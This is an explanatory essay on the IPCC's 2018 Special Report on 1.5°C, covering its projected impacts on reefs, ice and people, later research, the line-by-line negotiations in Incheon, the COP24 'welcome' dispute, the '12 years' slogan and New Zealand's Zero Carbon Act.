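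The projected ranges for sea level rise at 1.5°C and 2°C overlap heavily, but the difference between them is better known than either total because many of the same uncertainties affect both. Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues put the difference at about 0.1 metres by 2100, with a range of 0.04 to 0.16 metres. The smaller rise at 1.5°C would spare up to 10.4 million people from exposure to the effects of rising seas, assuming the 2010 population and no adaptation. Most of the difference would come after 2100. Hoegh-Guldberg's team had medium confidence that warming of around 1.5°C to 2°C could trigger instabilities in the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets and eventually raise the sea by several metres.

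The Arctic figures look more precise than the research behind them. Estimates of the chance of an ice-free summer in any given year at 2°C included 19%, 35%, and a range from 10% to over 99%, depending on how researchers corrected for models that simulated too little past ice loss. In all of them, the risk was much higher than at 1.5°C. Sea ice grows back within decades if temperatures fall, so a temporary overshoot would do it no lasting damage.

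The species figures are based on a study of 105,501 species by Warren and colleagues (2018). The team mapped the climate each species lives in now and worked out how much of that area would still suit it after further warming, allowing for species that can move. The study leaves out extreme weather and the effects of species on one another, such as a beetle losing the plant it eats even though the climate still suits the beetle.

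In their executive summary, Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues make a slip in a related figure, the share of land where one type of ecosystem gives way to another. They give 13% at 2°C and "approximately" half that at 1.5°C, but they put the 1.5°C figure at 4%. In the body of the chapter, they give 4% for 1°C of warming and about 6.5%, which is half of 13%, for 1.5°C.

The evidence on food was firmer about the direction of the effects than about their size. The authors had high confidence that yields of maize, rice and wheat would fall less at 1.5°C than at 2°C, especially in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia, and Central and South America. They expected the world to lose 7–10% of its rangeland livestock at about 2°C. They also expected small-scale fisheries in the tropics to suffer further as reefs, mangroves and seagrass declined.

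According to the Summary for Policymakers, holding warming to 1.5°C rather than 2°C could reduce the number of people both exposed to climate risks and susceptible to poverty by up to several hundred million by 2050. This estimate has medium confidence, and "up to" means the reduction could be much smaller. Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues write that there were too few studies to trace many aspects of poverty to climate change.

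### The coral result in detail

Reef-building corals live with algae that feed them. If the water stays unusually warm for several weeks, the corals bleach, expelling the algae and turning white. They can recover from bleaching, but may die if the heat is severe or returns too soon. Researchers therefore use climate models to estimate how often dangerous heat will reach each reef, and compare that with the time corals need to recover.

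Two studies were especially important. *Limiting global warming to 2°C is unlikely to save most coral reefs* (Frieler et al., 2013) calculated that preserving more than 10% of reefs would require holding warming below about 1.5°C. *Differential climate impacts for policy-relevant limits to global warming* (Schleussner, Lissner et al., 2016) found virtually all reefs at risk from 2050 onwards in a 2°C scenario. In its 1.5°C scenario, the share at risk was about 90% in 2050 and 70% by 2100. The report's range uses the same two numbers, so part of the range may reflect the date rather than uncertainty. Several members of the second team worked at Climate Analytics, which had campaigned for 1.5°C, but the two studies broadly agree.

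Schleussner, Lissner and colleagues counted reefs "at risk of severe degradation". Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues wrote that 70–90% of today's reefs "will disappear". This is a stronger claim, because a degraded reef may keep some living coral while losing most of its fish and its value as a breakwater.

The assumption about adaptation matters even more. If corals can tolerate no more heat in 2050 than they do now, almost any further warming is disastrous. When Frieler and colleagues used optimistic assumptions about how fast corals adapt, they projected long-term degradation for about a third of reefs (range 9% to 60%) under the lowest emission scenario. The headline loss of 70–90% is therefore much closer to what would happen if corals adapted little. Assuming little adaptation was defensible, because nobody had seen corals adapt at the optimistic rates across whole reefs, but a reader of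 the summary would not know that the result depended on it.

Before 2018, bleaching had already struck the Great Barrier Reef earlier than researchers had predicted, which gave little reason to expect a better outcome for reefs. A Guardian text archived by News Sniffer quotes the report's acknowledgement that "the research community has under-estimated climate risks for coral reefs".

The difference between losing 70–90% of reefs and losing 99% is also easy to underestimate. In *latest IPCC climate change report statements on coral reefs*, a post to a mailing list for coral scientists, Fenner (2018) gave the share that survives instead, which is 10–30% at 1.5°C and almost none at 2°C. Out of 1,000 reefs, 100 to 300 would remain at 1.5°C and fewer than ten at 2°C. The lower limit thus leaves at least ten times as many reefs, and the survivors could supply the larvae for any later recovery.

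Someone less impressed by the 1.5°C limit could use the same figures to argue that between 700 and 900 of the 1,000 reefs die even if governments meet it, and that the extra half degree kills at most 300 more. Both descriptions are accurate. Which one seems more important depends on whether a person cares mainly about how many reefs are lost or whether any survive.

### Where the two levels could not be separated

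Marzeion and colleagues (2018) estimated that melting glaciers would raise sea level by 54 to 97 millimetres by 2100 at 1.5°C, and by 63 to 112 millimetres at 2°C. The ranges mostly overlap because glaciers respond slowly to warming. Much of the ice they will lose this century is already bound to melt because of past warming. The two levels may still leave very different amounts of ice in later centuries.

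More than a billion people depend on monsoon rain, but Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues found no study that had compared it at 1.5°C and 2°C. They therefore had low confidence in any difference between the two. That rating reflects a lack of research rather than a finding that the extra half degree makes no difference.

Only two studies had directly compared tropical cyclones at 1.5°C and 2°C. One, which used the HAPPI design, found small differences, with fewer cyclones overall at 2°C but more of the most intense ones. The Special Report gave this finding low confidence. It also found no evidence that the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, would weaken by a significantly different amount at the two levels.

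### Warming, population and development

A study cannot show how much of the harm comes from warming if it lets climate, population and people's ability to protect themselves change at the same time.

Two droughts in Syria show how warming and population growth can combine to make a drought worse. Rainfall fell short by similar amounts in 1960 and 2008, but the later drought was worse, partly because the region had warmed, so more water evaporated, and partly because the population needing water had grown from 5 million to 22 million.

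Studies usually hold population and vulnerability fixed and change only the climate, so that any difference in impacts comes from warming alone. Alfieri and colleagues (2017) did this for river floods and found that their impact would rise by 100% at 1.5°C and by 170% at 2°C, compared with 1976–2005. The heatwave and sea-level figures above use similar assumptions. These estimates leave out the fact that populations will grow and people will build sea walls and buy air conditioners. If the same shares of a population of ten billion faced severe heatwaves, the gap between 1.5°C and 2°C would be 2.3 billion people instead of 1.7 billion.

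When researchers do let societies change, social differences often affect the results more than the extra half degree of warming does. Arnell and Lloyd-Hughes (2014) estimated that 26 to 34 million fewer people would face increased flooding in 2050 at about 1.5°C than at 2°C, but the results varied more between their scenarios of economic and population growth than between the two levels of warming. Similarly, limiting warming to 1.5°C might halve the share of people who face greater water stress because of climate change, but Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues expected social and economic factors to affect water scarcity more than the climate would.

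A government could reasonably conclude that money spent on flood defences or clean water would help more people by 2050 than the extra emissions cuts needed to limit warming to 1.5°C instead of 2°C. That argument is much weaker for reefs, species and ice, which economic growth cannot protect from heat. It also fails for places where people have already adapted as far as they can.

### The reasons for concern

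The Special Report combined all this evidence using a diagram from earlier assessments that groups climate risks into five "reasons for concern". Each has a column along a temperature scale, which changes colour as the risk rises from undetectable to moderate, high and very high. Experts judge where each change of colour belongs, so the diagram summarises informed opinion and contains no new measurements.

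| Reason for concern | Change in risk | Warming at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems, such as reefs | High to very high | 1.5–2°C |
| Extreme weather | Moderate to high | 1–1.5°C |
| Uneven distribution of impacts | Moderate to high | 1.5–2°C |
| Global aggregate impacts, such as economic damage | Moderate to high | 1.5–2.5°C |
| Large-scale singular events, such as ice-sheet collapse | Moderate to high | 1–2.5°C |

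Two of the five changes lie wholly between 1.5°C and 2°C, which gave supporters of the lower limit a simple picture to point to. The change for extreme weather comes before 1.5°C, so that risk is already high at the limit. The special report also placed the changes in four of the five columns at lower temperatures than the fifth assessment had. In the fifth assessment, for instance, the risk to unique systems became very high at 2.6°C. The changes moved because researchers had learned more about reefs, the Arctic and the West Antarctic ice sheet in the four years between the reports.

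### What later research changed

The panel's sixth assessment, whose volumes on physical science and impacts came out in 2021 and 2022, confirmed the general result with newer models. A hot extreme that occurred once in 50 years in the late nineteenth century would occur about 8.6 times as often at 1.5°C and 13.9 times as often at 2°C. The assessment again placed risks at lower temperatures than earlier reports had. The impacts volume put the change from high to very high risk for unique and threatened systems at about 1.5°C, within a range of 1.2°C to 2°C.

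Some contrasts between 1.5°C and 2°C became less sharp in the sixth assessment. It found that the Arctic would likely be practically free of sea ice in at least one September before 2050 under every scenario it considered, even the one with the lowest emissions. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of one such summer per century at 1.5°C. It also estimated that 3–14% of the land species assessed would face a very high risk of extinction at 1.5°C, and 3–18% at 2°C. Extinction risk and loss of range are different measures, so this does not overturn the work of Warren and colleagues, but quoting only the halving of range losses makes the difference between 1.5°C and 2°C look clearer than it is.

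The newer evidence on reefs is mostly worse. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, by 160 authors from 23 countries, concluded that warm-water corals "are crossing their thermal tipping point", according to the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper. The report's central estimate for that physical threshold is 1.2°C, which human-caused warming had passed by 2024. Down To Earth's *Fading reefs* describes attempts to preserve coral spawn and breed hardier corals, which the scientists involved admit may fall short unless warming stays below 1.5°C. If these attempts succeed, the old assumption that corals adapt little will have been too pessimistic for some reefs.

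Observations of reefs provide a separate check on such projections. The Global Coral Reef Monitoring Network's *Status of Coral Reefs of the World* (2026) covers 1980 to 2024 and finds that reefs in many regions are changing at an unprecedented rate. It names both rising ocean temperatures and local pressures as causes. A country can reduce local pressures on its own reefs, such as pollution and overfishing, without waiting for the rest of the world to cut emissions.

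Research on ice sheets has cast the most doubt on the idea that 1.5°C is safe. The sixth assessment estimated, with low confidence, that the sea would rise by 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming stopped at 1.5°C, and by 2 to 6 metres if it stopped at 2°C. In *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets*, Stokes, Bamber and colleagues (2025) combined satellite records, models and evidence from past warm periods. They concluded that even the 1.2°C of recent years, if it lasted, would probably raise the sea by several metres over the coming centuries. They hypothesise that a safe level for the ice sheets may be about 1°C, which was reached in 2017, or lower, but say this needs more work.

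## Whether the report endorsed the limit

The panel's rules forbid it to recommend a limit, and the Summary for Policymakers does not tell governments to prefer 1.5°C to 2°C. Yet even professional note-takers took the report as something like advice. The closing analysis in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC-48)* (2018) credits the panel with "a clear message on the vital importance of greater ambition".

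### The argument for neutrality

The case for the report's neutrality is that governments chose the limit and asked the panel for its consequences. The report's findings are conditional, and stating what follows from a condition does not mean endorsing the condition. On this view, the report endorsed neither 1.5°C nor 2°C.

Similarly, an engineer can tell a town council that a bridge for 40-tonne lorries needs thicker beams than one for 20-tonne lorries without having an opinion on whether the town should admit lorries.

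Scientists contributed to the governments' choice of limit by advising island states and testifying in the expert dialogue. This does little to weaken the argument, because the panel itself had recommended no limit, and the accuracy of a finding about reefs at 1.5°C does not depend on who first proposed the number. But the scientists' involvement is a reason to check the work of researchers who had campaigned for the limit.

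Some of the report's findings are unconditional statements of fact, such as the finding that people have caused about 1.0°C of warming. But accepting a fact about past warming doesn't commit anyone to a limit either, so the argument needs only a small correction.

Each finding in the report could be neutral without the report as a whole being neutral. A surgeon can describe an operation entirely in true conditional sentences and still steer the patient by listing ten benefits and leaving out the months of recovery. Judging whether the report was neutral therefore also requires examining what it compared and what it left out.

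### Why 2°C, and not 1°C or 3°C

Whether 1.5°C of warming looks like a gain or a loss depends on the comparison. It saves 10–30% of coral reefs compared with 2°C, but is a catastrophe for them compared with the 1°C of warming that had already happened by 2017. Governments' pledges at the time pointed to about 3°C by the end of the century, according to an AFP dispatch, *S. Arabia backs down from blocking UN climate report* (Hood, 2018). Comparing 1.5°C with 2°C was therefore optimistic, because it treated 2°C as what would happen otherwise. A comparison with 3°C would have shown how much the world could gain by reaching 2°C, and the last half degree would have been only part of the total gain.

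Choosing a comparator is therefore a value choice, in the sense that it determines which situation counts as normal and which changes count as losses. Some delegates in Incheon made a similar point. Zimbabwe and Egypt objected to the emphasis on the difference between 1.5°C and 2°C and wanted the summary to start from the impacts of 1.5°C itself. Egypt and India raised the same objection about the number of people at risk from sea-level rise. An author explained that researchers could robustly estimate the difference between the two levels, but not the number at risk at either. Policymakers therefore learned how many fewer people would be at risk at 1.5°C but not how many would remain at risk, which India thought would be hard to explain to them.

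The comparison between 1.5°C and 2°C came from governments, through the Paris Agreement and then the report's outline. It was also the more useful comparison for a negotiator deciding how hard to push for a limit below 2°C. The report compared 1.5°C with the present as well. A headline in the approved summary describes the risks at 1.5°C as higher than at present but lower than at 2°C.

This defence shows that the authors did not pick the comparator to favour an answer. The comparator was still not neutral, because the governments had built a value choice into the commission and the authors kept it in most of the report.

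### The missing total cost

A second complaint about selection is that the report describes the harm avoided by a lower limit in far more detail than the cost of meeting it. Saudi Arabia raised this complaint on the first day in Incheon, and the authors drafted two new paragraphs on costs during the week.

The Special Report on 1.5°C puts energy-related investment in mitigation in 1.5°C pathways at about $900 billion a year from 2015 to 2050. It also finds that the marginal cost, the price of avoiding the last tonne of emissions, is several times higher for 1.5°C than for 2°C.

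A high marginal cost does not necessarily mean a high total cost. Suppose a factory avoids 100 tonnes of emissions, the first 99 at $10 each and the last at $300. Its marginal cost is $300 a tonne, but its average cost is about $13. Several countries asked for a sentence explaining this, but the approved paragraph notes only that the literature distinguishes marginal from total costs. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Saudi Arabia and others wanted the marginal figure because it makes limiting warming to 1.5°C look expensive.

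The summary gives no total to compare with it, as Bose (2018) points out in *New IPCC report on global warming of 1.5°C adopted*, written for the Third World Network.

The omission could favour either limit. The report gives a long list of avoided harms and no total cost, which helps the case for 1.5°C. But readers who take its one striking cost figure as a total will overestimate the expense, and the harms have no total in money either. According to a footnote, lives, cultural heritage and ecosystem services are hard to price. The report could not assess studies that nobody had written, and it disclosed the gap. Without either total, it cannot support a cost-benefit case for any limit.

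### Six days in Incheon

The individual sentences received their closest scrutiny at the approval session. Governments had prepared their comments on a draft dated 4 June, but the authors issued a new one on the evening of 30 September, the night before the meeting. Saudi Arabia, Tanzania, India and others complained that they had spent their effort on the wrong text. Bose notes that some delegations had instructions from their capitals that applied only to the June version. The delegates agreed to work from a copy with the changes marked.

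News outlets had already disagreed about the drafts of the summary. Climate Home News, which published leaked versions from January and June, judged that the June one made a stronger case for rapid emissions cuts. Down To Earth, in *Countries negotiate key messages of IPCC's controversial special report*, found the January version starker.

Saudi Arabia next asked for a general paragraph in the introduction about gaps in knowledge, and the United States, China and Belgium supported the request. The European Union called such a qualifier unusual, and St Lucia pointed to the 6,000 works the authors had surveyed. Jim Skea, co-chair of Working Group III, offered a compromise sentence referring readers to the gaps identified in the chapters.

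The table below compares some passages in the IPCC's *Final Draft Summary for Policymakers* of 30 September 2018 with the text governments approved six days later.

| Subject | Draft of 30 September | Approved text |
|---|---|---|
| Ecosystems on land and coasts | 1.5°C "has important benefits" compared with 2°C | Lower impacts at 1.5°C, with no mention of benefits |
| Sustainable development | 1.5°C "would make it easier to achieve" many aspects of it | More impacts avoided at 1.5°C, if synergies are maximised and trade-offs minimised |
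| Land changing from one type of ecosystem to another | About 13% at 2°C and half that at 1.5°C | Figures for 1°C and 2°C with ranges, and an interpolation for 1.5°C |
| Ethics and equity | "Central to this report" | Can help address the uneven distribution of harm |

Haiti raised the objection to "benefits", and Cuba, the Dominican Republic, St Lucia, St Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago supported it. Several of these countries had campaigned for the 1.5°C limit, but they preferred neutral wording because they feared policymakers would conclude that 1.5°C of warming was good for their countries, when it would still do them serious harm.

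China objected to "easier to achieve" because measures to cut emissions could have large drawbacks. An author replied that the phrase had a strong basis in the literature, but the approved headline omits it. The draft weighed these drawbacks against the climate impacts avoided by the lower limit and concluded that development would be easier at 1.5°C. The approved headline covers only the avoided impacts, leaving readers to weigh them against the drawbacks. It is closer to a conditional finding than the draft was, and much less informative.

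Some changes made the text more accurate, though the governments that sought them may have had mixed motives. Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and India pointed out that the study behind the ecosystem figures had compared 1°C with 2°C, not 1.5°C with 2°C. Belgium, supported by six other countries, opposed a footnote about this and warned that the request came close to interfering with the scientists' work. The revised paragraph nevertheless stated the 1°C figure openly. In the paragraph on fish catches, the United States got "models" changed to "one global fishery model".

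Governments found it harder to agree on coal. Germany, France, Canada and others wanted to restore a passage from the June draft on how steeply coal's share of energy falls in 1.5°C pathways. Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Pakistan, Estonia and the United States opposed singling out one fossil fuel. The United States then asked for other energy sources to be treated the same way, and the final paragraph covers coal, gas, renewables, nuclear power, and fossil fuels with carbon capture. This satisfied both sides and kept the finding about coal.

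A paragraph on investment lost more information before it was approved. An earlier version included a finding that investment in extracting and converting fossil fuels would fall by about a quarter over two decades. The approved version gives only the total investment the energy system needs, about $2.4 trillion a year. The deleted sentence stated a conditional finding and recommended nothing, so its removal shows that governments can make a summary less informative without making it more neutral.

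Delegates fight over such wording partly because they will use it elsewhere. *Politics of approval*, a study of these sessions, describes authors and delegates reusing the sentences they fought for, and their grievances over those they lost, in later work. The chapters also had to match the new summary. The IPCC's *Changes to the Underlying Scientific-Technical Assessment*, a 16-page list dated 6 October 2018, states that none of the changes altered a substantive finding.

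### The sentence about national pledges

A dispute over comparing governments' pledges with the limit nearly blocked the summary. The draft headline referred to the gap between 1.5°C and the pledges, officially called "nationally determined contributions" (NDCs). Saudi Arabia, supported by Egypt, wanted the reference removed. It argued that the pledges lay outside the mandate, that some depended on financial support from other countries, and that assessing them was policy-prescriptive.

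The European Union replied that the outline required the authors to assess how fast countries were moving in relation to 1.5°C. The Netherlands called the text policy-relevant but not prescriptive, and Trinidad and Tobago considered it critically important. The authors suggested dropping the pledges' official name and calling them ambitions submitted under the Paris Agreement. Two countries rejected this because everyone would still know what the phrase meant.

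The argument went on through Friday night. On Saturday both sides opposed a version that mentioned the Paris Agreement but not NDCs. Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Ecuador did not want the agreement mentioned, while France, Belgium, Grenada, the Marshall Islands, and St Kitts and Nevis wanted the official name back. Around midday the chair suspended the sitting and warned that the report "hangs in the balance", according to Hood.

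Skea then used the rule on recording differing views, which few delegates had ever needed. He judged that most delegates favoured the compromise version and proposed accepting it and recording the objections of Saudi Arabia and Egypt. The session approved the summary that afternoon, 22 hours late.

Saudi Arabia apparently avoided a footnote in the summary, which ministers and journalists would read, and put its protest in the minutes instead. A participant told Hood that Saudi Arabia withdrew its objection just before it would have appeared in a footnote: "It was a game of chicken, and the Saudi's blinked first." But the IPCC's official record of the session includes a Saudi statement of "substantial disagreement". Saudi Arabia made the statement as a condition of accepting the summary, and listed 32 places in the full report that mention NDCs.

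Saudi Arabia and Egypt had a name removed, and the approved passage calls the pledges "nationally stated mitigation ambitions". It still states that pathways reflecting them "would not limit global warming to 1.5°C".

Their charge of prescriptiveness is weak. The sentence states that the pledges governments had put in writing do not match the limit they had also put in writing. A government could respond by strengthening its pledge or by giving up on 1.5°C, and the sentence does not recommend either. It sounds like a reproach only to someone who already thinks the limit should be met. The claim about the mandate is not much stronger, because the Paris decision had already compared the pledges with 2°C and left the figure for 1.5°C to the special report.

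### Approval without endorsement

The United States, which then planned to leave the Paris Agreement, recorded its own reservation at the closing session. It said that accepting the report did not imply endorsing its findings, because the panel does not discuss the chapters line by line. Approving the summary meant only that it was consistent with the full report. Bose remarks that the American delegation had been very vocal in negotiating that summary.

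The statement was correct about the procedures, but the American reservation was about the findings, and the question of neutrality is about the limit. A government can accept every number in the report and still consider 1.5°C not worth the effort, or want the limit on moral grounds while doubting many of the projections. If approval did not bind governments to the findings, it can hardly have bound them to a view on the limit.

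### What the press release added

The panel published the summary on 8 October with a press release, which governments do not approve line by line. The release's second sentence refers to "clear benefits to people and natural ecosystems" from limiting warming to 1.5°C rather than 2°C. It also quotes Priyadarshi Shukla, a co-chair of Working Group III, as saying that the lower level would reduce harm, "making it easier to achieve" the UN's development goals. Delegates had removed "benefits" and "easier to achieve" from the summary's headlines two days earlier.

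On the mildest reading, "benefits" only compares two levels of warming, and the sentence does not recommend the lower one. Almost everyone thinks a living reef is better than a dead one, but something can have clear benefits and still cost too much. Even so, the sentence mentions the benefits without the costs, in the text most likely to reach newspapers. Debra Roberts, co-chair of Working Group II, went further in the same release, calling the next few years "probably the most important in our history" without attaching a condition. The approved summary keeps to conditional findings much more strictly than the announcement does.

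### Neutral, prescriptive, or open about values

The panel holds that the report informed a choice and left it to governments. Delegates discussing the four illustrative pathways agreed on a footnote stating that the pathways were not intended to be prescriptive.

Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist find the report prescriptive in effect. In a chapter of *Influence*, edited by De Pryck and Hulme (2022), they argue that it focused less on compiling evidence and more on formulating proposals than earlier assessments did, largely because of its emphasis on pathways. They write that including nuclear power and large-scale carbon removal in many pathways "can and will be interpreted as the Panel advocating these technologies". They also find the selection lopsided because all four illustrative pathways assume that economies can keep growing while emissions fall, and none involves a change in the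 economic order.

Critics go too far in calling the pathways "recommendations". The report describes large-scale carbon dioxide removal as unproven, and P1 uses no BECCS at all. But their point about selection is sound, and a footnote is not enough to address it. No illustrative pathway shows governments what 1.5°C would mean without economic growth. This criticism concerns how the report treats the means of reaching 1.5°C, and it leaves open whether the report favoured the limit itself.

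Saudi Arabia also called parts of the report prescriptive, but it asked the panel to say less about policy, while Lidskog and Sundqvist want it to say more. They argue that science and policy are so closely entwined in the panel's work that the panel should acknowledge this and give advice openly. They cite David Victor, who helped write the fifth assessment and argued in 2015 that seeking consensus and avoiding controversy had made the panel largely irrelevant to climate policy.

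They concede that few governments would gladly let an international panel evaluate their policies, and that researchers may be poorly equipped for such disputes. The meeting in Incheon supports this view. A factual sentence about pledges kept delegates there up all night, and an explicit recommendation would probably have had no chance of approval.

The Summary for Policymakers could have been open about values without giving advice. It could have explained why the report compared 1.5°C with 2°C, and shown the main results beside those for present-day warming or 3°C. This would have helped readers notice how much the comparison shapes the results. Governments might have resisted even this. The draft called ethics and equity central to the report and listed "reconsideration of values" among the conditions for reconciling 1.5°C with development, but neither phrase is in the approved summary.

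### Which limit the text prefers

The approved summary states clearly that risks to people and nature are lower at 1.5°C than at 2°C, and that current pledges would not keep warming to 1.5°C. It also reports that meeting the lower limit would require changes on an unprecedented scale and have a higher marginal cost than meeting the 2°C limit. It does not state whether the harm avoided is worth the effort, how to weigh a reef in one country against a coal town in another, or whether governments ought to keep the limit they adopted.

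A reader has to add a principle to these findings to arrive at a preferred limit. Someone who believes rich countries must prevent island states from becoming uninhabitable if they can will find strong grounds in the report for preferring 1.5°C. Someone who would accept a stricter limit only if its total benefits were shown to exceed its total costs will not find that calculation in the report, and could keep 2°C while accepting all the report's figures.

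## What governments, courts and campaigners made of the report

As members of the IPCC, governments had accepted the report in Incheon, meaning they took it as a fair account of the research. As parties to the climate convention, they could also welcome it, which would express diplomatic approval but create no duties. They could also adopt policies based on its findings. A government could do any one of these without the others. Two months after accepting the report, governments failed to agree to welcome it, but within about a year at least one parliament had written its numbers into law.

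### "Welcome" or "note"

The dispute broke out in December 2018 at COP24 in Katowice, Poland. It took place in the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA), where the convention's parties discuss scientific matters. The chair, Paul Watkinson of France, had proposed a paragraph that "noted" the report and "welcomed the efforts" of its authors. On 8 December the Maldives, speaking for AOSIS, asked the body to welcome the report itself. The least developed countries, a group of Latin American states, Norway, South Korea and others agreed, according to statements transcribed in *A storm in a Katowice tea cup* (2018), a post on the campaigning blog REDD-Monitor. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait wanted to keep the chair's text.

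Their reasons differed. The US State Department said that welcoming the report "would denote endorsement", according to Inquirer's *200 countries in climate summit ‘welcome’ scientific report*. This was consistent with the reservation the US had recorded in Incheon. Russia welcomed the authors' work but thought it enough to note the report. Saudi Arabia complained mainly about procedure. Its negotiator, Ayman Shasly, told Carbon Brief that the small islands should have objected in the negotiating room, where everyone had agreed on a clean text, rather than in the plenary. St Kitts and Nevis replied that the dispute was about more than the choice of a word, because the convention was refusing to welcome a report it had requested.

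Watkinson suspended the meeting, and delegates argued in a huddle in front of the stage for more than an hour. He then offered a compromise that removed "noted" and welcomed only the experts' efforts. The European Union, the Maldives, Ethiopia and Colombia rejected it as too weak. Under the convention's rules, the item then passed automatically to the next session.

The four countries were the only ones to refuse the word "welcome", and many headlines accused them of blocking the report. But all four would have accepted the original paragraph. The report's supporters turned down the compromise, preferring no conclusion to a lukewarm one on record.

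A week later the full conference agreed on wording. The decision, in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-fourth session* (2019), "welcomes the timely completion" of the report, rather than the report itself. Other paragraphs, more useful to the report's supporters, thank the panel for "reflecting the best available science" and invite governments to use the report in their discussions under all relevant agenda items. The decision also asked SBSTA to consider the report in June 2019.

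### How the matter closed in Bonn

Before that session opened in Bonn, some parties objected to giving the report its own agenda item. Watkinson settled this in private with what TWN's *Controversy over the IPCC’s 1.5°C Special Report (SR1.5)* calls a "gentlemen's agreement". Governments would discuss the substance and finish the item at that session, adopting procedural conclusions if they could not agree on substantive ones. This favoured the governments that wanted to say little, because they would get their way if time ran out.

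Saudi Arabia used the talks to press for a list of gaps in knowledge, such as the shortage of research on how impacts differ between 1.5°C and 2°C. The gaps were real and came from the report itself. AOSIS replied that the gaps were a reason to discuss the report further, and proposed workshops. By 26 June the draft had 16 paragraphs. One took note of the 2030 level of greenhouse gas emissions that would hold warming to 1.5°C, and four dealt with gaps and methodological problems.

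Delegates had gone through six paragraphs when the EU proposed a shorter version of the remaining ten. AOSIS, the United States and many others wanted to see it. Saudi Arabia refused to look at a text that others had prepared without it, and India called the proposal a "bolt from the blue". The session ended without agreement.

The next day Watkinson proposed five procedural paragraphs. AOSIS resisted, while Russia, the EU, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Norway, India and Iran supported him. The adopted text, the UNFCCC's *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2019), thanks the scientists again, notes that governments have exchanged views, and declares work on the agenda item complete. It contains no figure for 2030. According to the French policy institute IDDRI, Saudi Arabia and Iran had worked to keep the conclusions procedural, without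 any explicit link to the new pledges due in 2020.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–27 June 2019* (2019) records that delegates and campaigners protested with the slogan "Science is not negotiable". Belize's UN ambassador, Lois Young, told the BBC that the effort was a move to have the report "almost erased from existence" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2019). That overstates the result, since the Katowice invitation to use the report still stood and the Bonn text again calls it the best available science. Despite the invitation, one party at the same session opposed even mentioning the report in the terms for a review of the convention's work on loss and damage.

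### "Twelve years"

Outside the negotiations, the report became known for the figure of 12 years, which it had not presented as a deadline. In the pathways with no or limited overshoot, CO2 emissions fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030. The report came out in 2018, 12 years before the end of that period. An AFP dispatch carried by the Bangladeshi news agency BSS reported fairly accurately that emissions had to drop by nearly half "within 12 years" to cap warming at 1.5°C. The Guardian's headline on the day of publication was less precise, saying that the world had 12 years to limit a climate catastrophe. Campaigners shortened this to "we have 12 years".

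The short version leaves out that the cuts belong to pathways for 1.5°C. It also leaves out the odds and the need to reach net zero around 2050, so the deadline sounds like the date of a disaster. People probably also read it that way because 2030 happened to be the earliest year in which the report expected warming to reach 1.5°C at the current rate.

Myles Allen, who led the work on the report's opening chapter, objected in April 2019 that campaigners had mistaken the limit for a physical threshold. In *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (Allen, 2019), a post on the Oxford Martin School website, he supports the teenagers on climate strike but asks them to be careful with the 12-year figure. "Please stop saying something globally bad is going to happen in 2030," he writes. He adds that bad things are already happening, that every half degree matters,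 and that the panel has drawn no boundary at 1.5°C with "climate dragons" beyond it.

The slogan also understates the urgency if people take it to mean that they have 12 years to start cutting emissions. At the 2018 rate of 42 Gt a year, the world would emit 504 Gt of CO2 in 12 years. That would leave 76 Gt of the 580 Gt budget for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C, or less than two years of emissions. The smaller budget, for a two-in-three chance, would already have run out. To nearly halve emissions by 2030, as in the pathways, the world had to start cutting them at once.

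Some scientists still found the date useful. Daniel Swain, a climate scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought the 2030 date helped people see how much depended on the next decade, though he said no scientist claims there is a "magical threshold" that determines whether the climate remains habitable, according to UCLA's *Daniel Swain in InsideClimate News*. Net zero in 2050 falls long after the term of any government now in office, and a nearer date makes it easier to hold politicians to account.

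The most direct criticism came from social scientists. In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Asayama, Bellamy, Geden and two co-authors argue that the report paved the way for talk of a fixed deadline, and that the IPCC should take responsibility for this and openly challenge the idea. One danger arises when the deadline passes. If no visible catastrophe follows, the people who announced it look foolish, and if the world has missed the necessary cuts, others may conclude that it is too late to bother.

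Seven prominent figures in climate policy had set a shorter deadline in June 2017, in a *Nature* essay called "Three years to safeguard our climate". They warned that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising, or even stayed level, after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) marked the end of the three years with the question "Now what?" Governments continued to discuss how to meet the same goals.

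The call for the IPCC to speak up is reasonable. The panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do, but it breaks no rule by correcting a misreading of its findings. Individual authors such as Allen made the correction instead, and they reached far fewer people than the slogan had.

Greta Thunberg, the Swedish activist whose school strike had inspired the protests, submitted the report to the US Congress in September 2019 in place of her own testimony. She told members to listen to the scientists instead of her, and to "unite behind the science". She had begun her strike in August 2018, seven weeks before the report came out, and the report then gave the strikers a date and an authority to cite.

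Thunberg's phrase leaves out the value judgement needed to get from the report's findings to a demand to hold warming to 1.5°C. This hardly mattered for her purposes, because governments had already promised in Paris to pursue that limit, and she could ask them to keep the promise.

### Findings turned into laws and pledges

New Zealand's Zero Carbon Act of November 2019 shows the report's influence unusually clearly. It requires most greenhouse gases to reach net zero by 2050, but methane from livestock and waste has a separate target of 24–47% below its 2017 level. The Summary for Policymakers gives the same range for the fall in agricultural methane between 2010 and 2050 in the middle half of the 1.5°C pathways.

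New Zealand's parliament had turned a description of model results into a legal duty. The range in the report shows how much the pathways differ for the whole world. It does not imply that New Zealand, a rich country with many cattle, should cut emissions by the same percentage as the world. Applying the global range to New Zealand was a political decision about fairness, and politicians could reverse it. In October 2025 the government announced a lower range of 14–24%.

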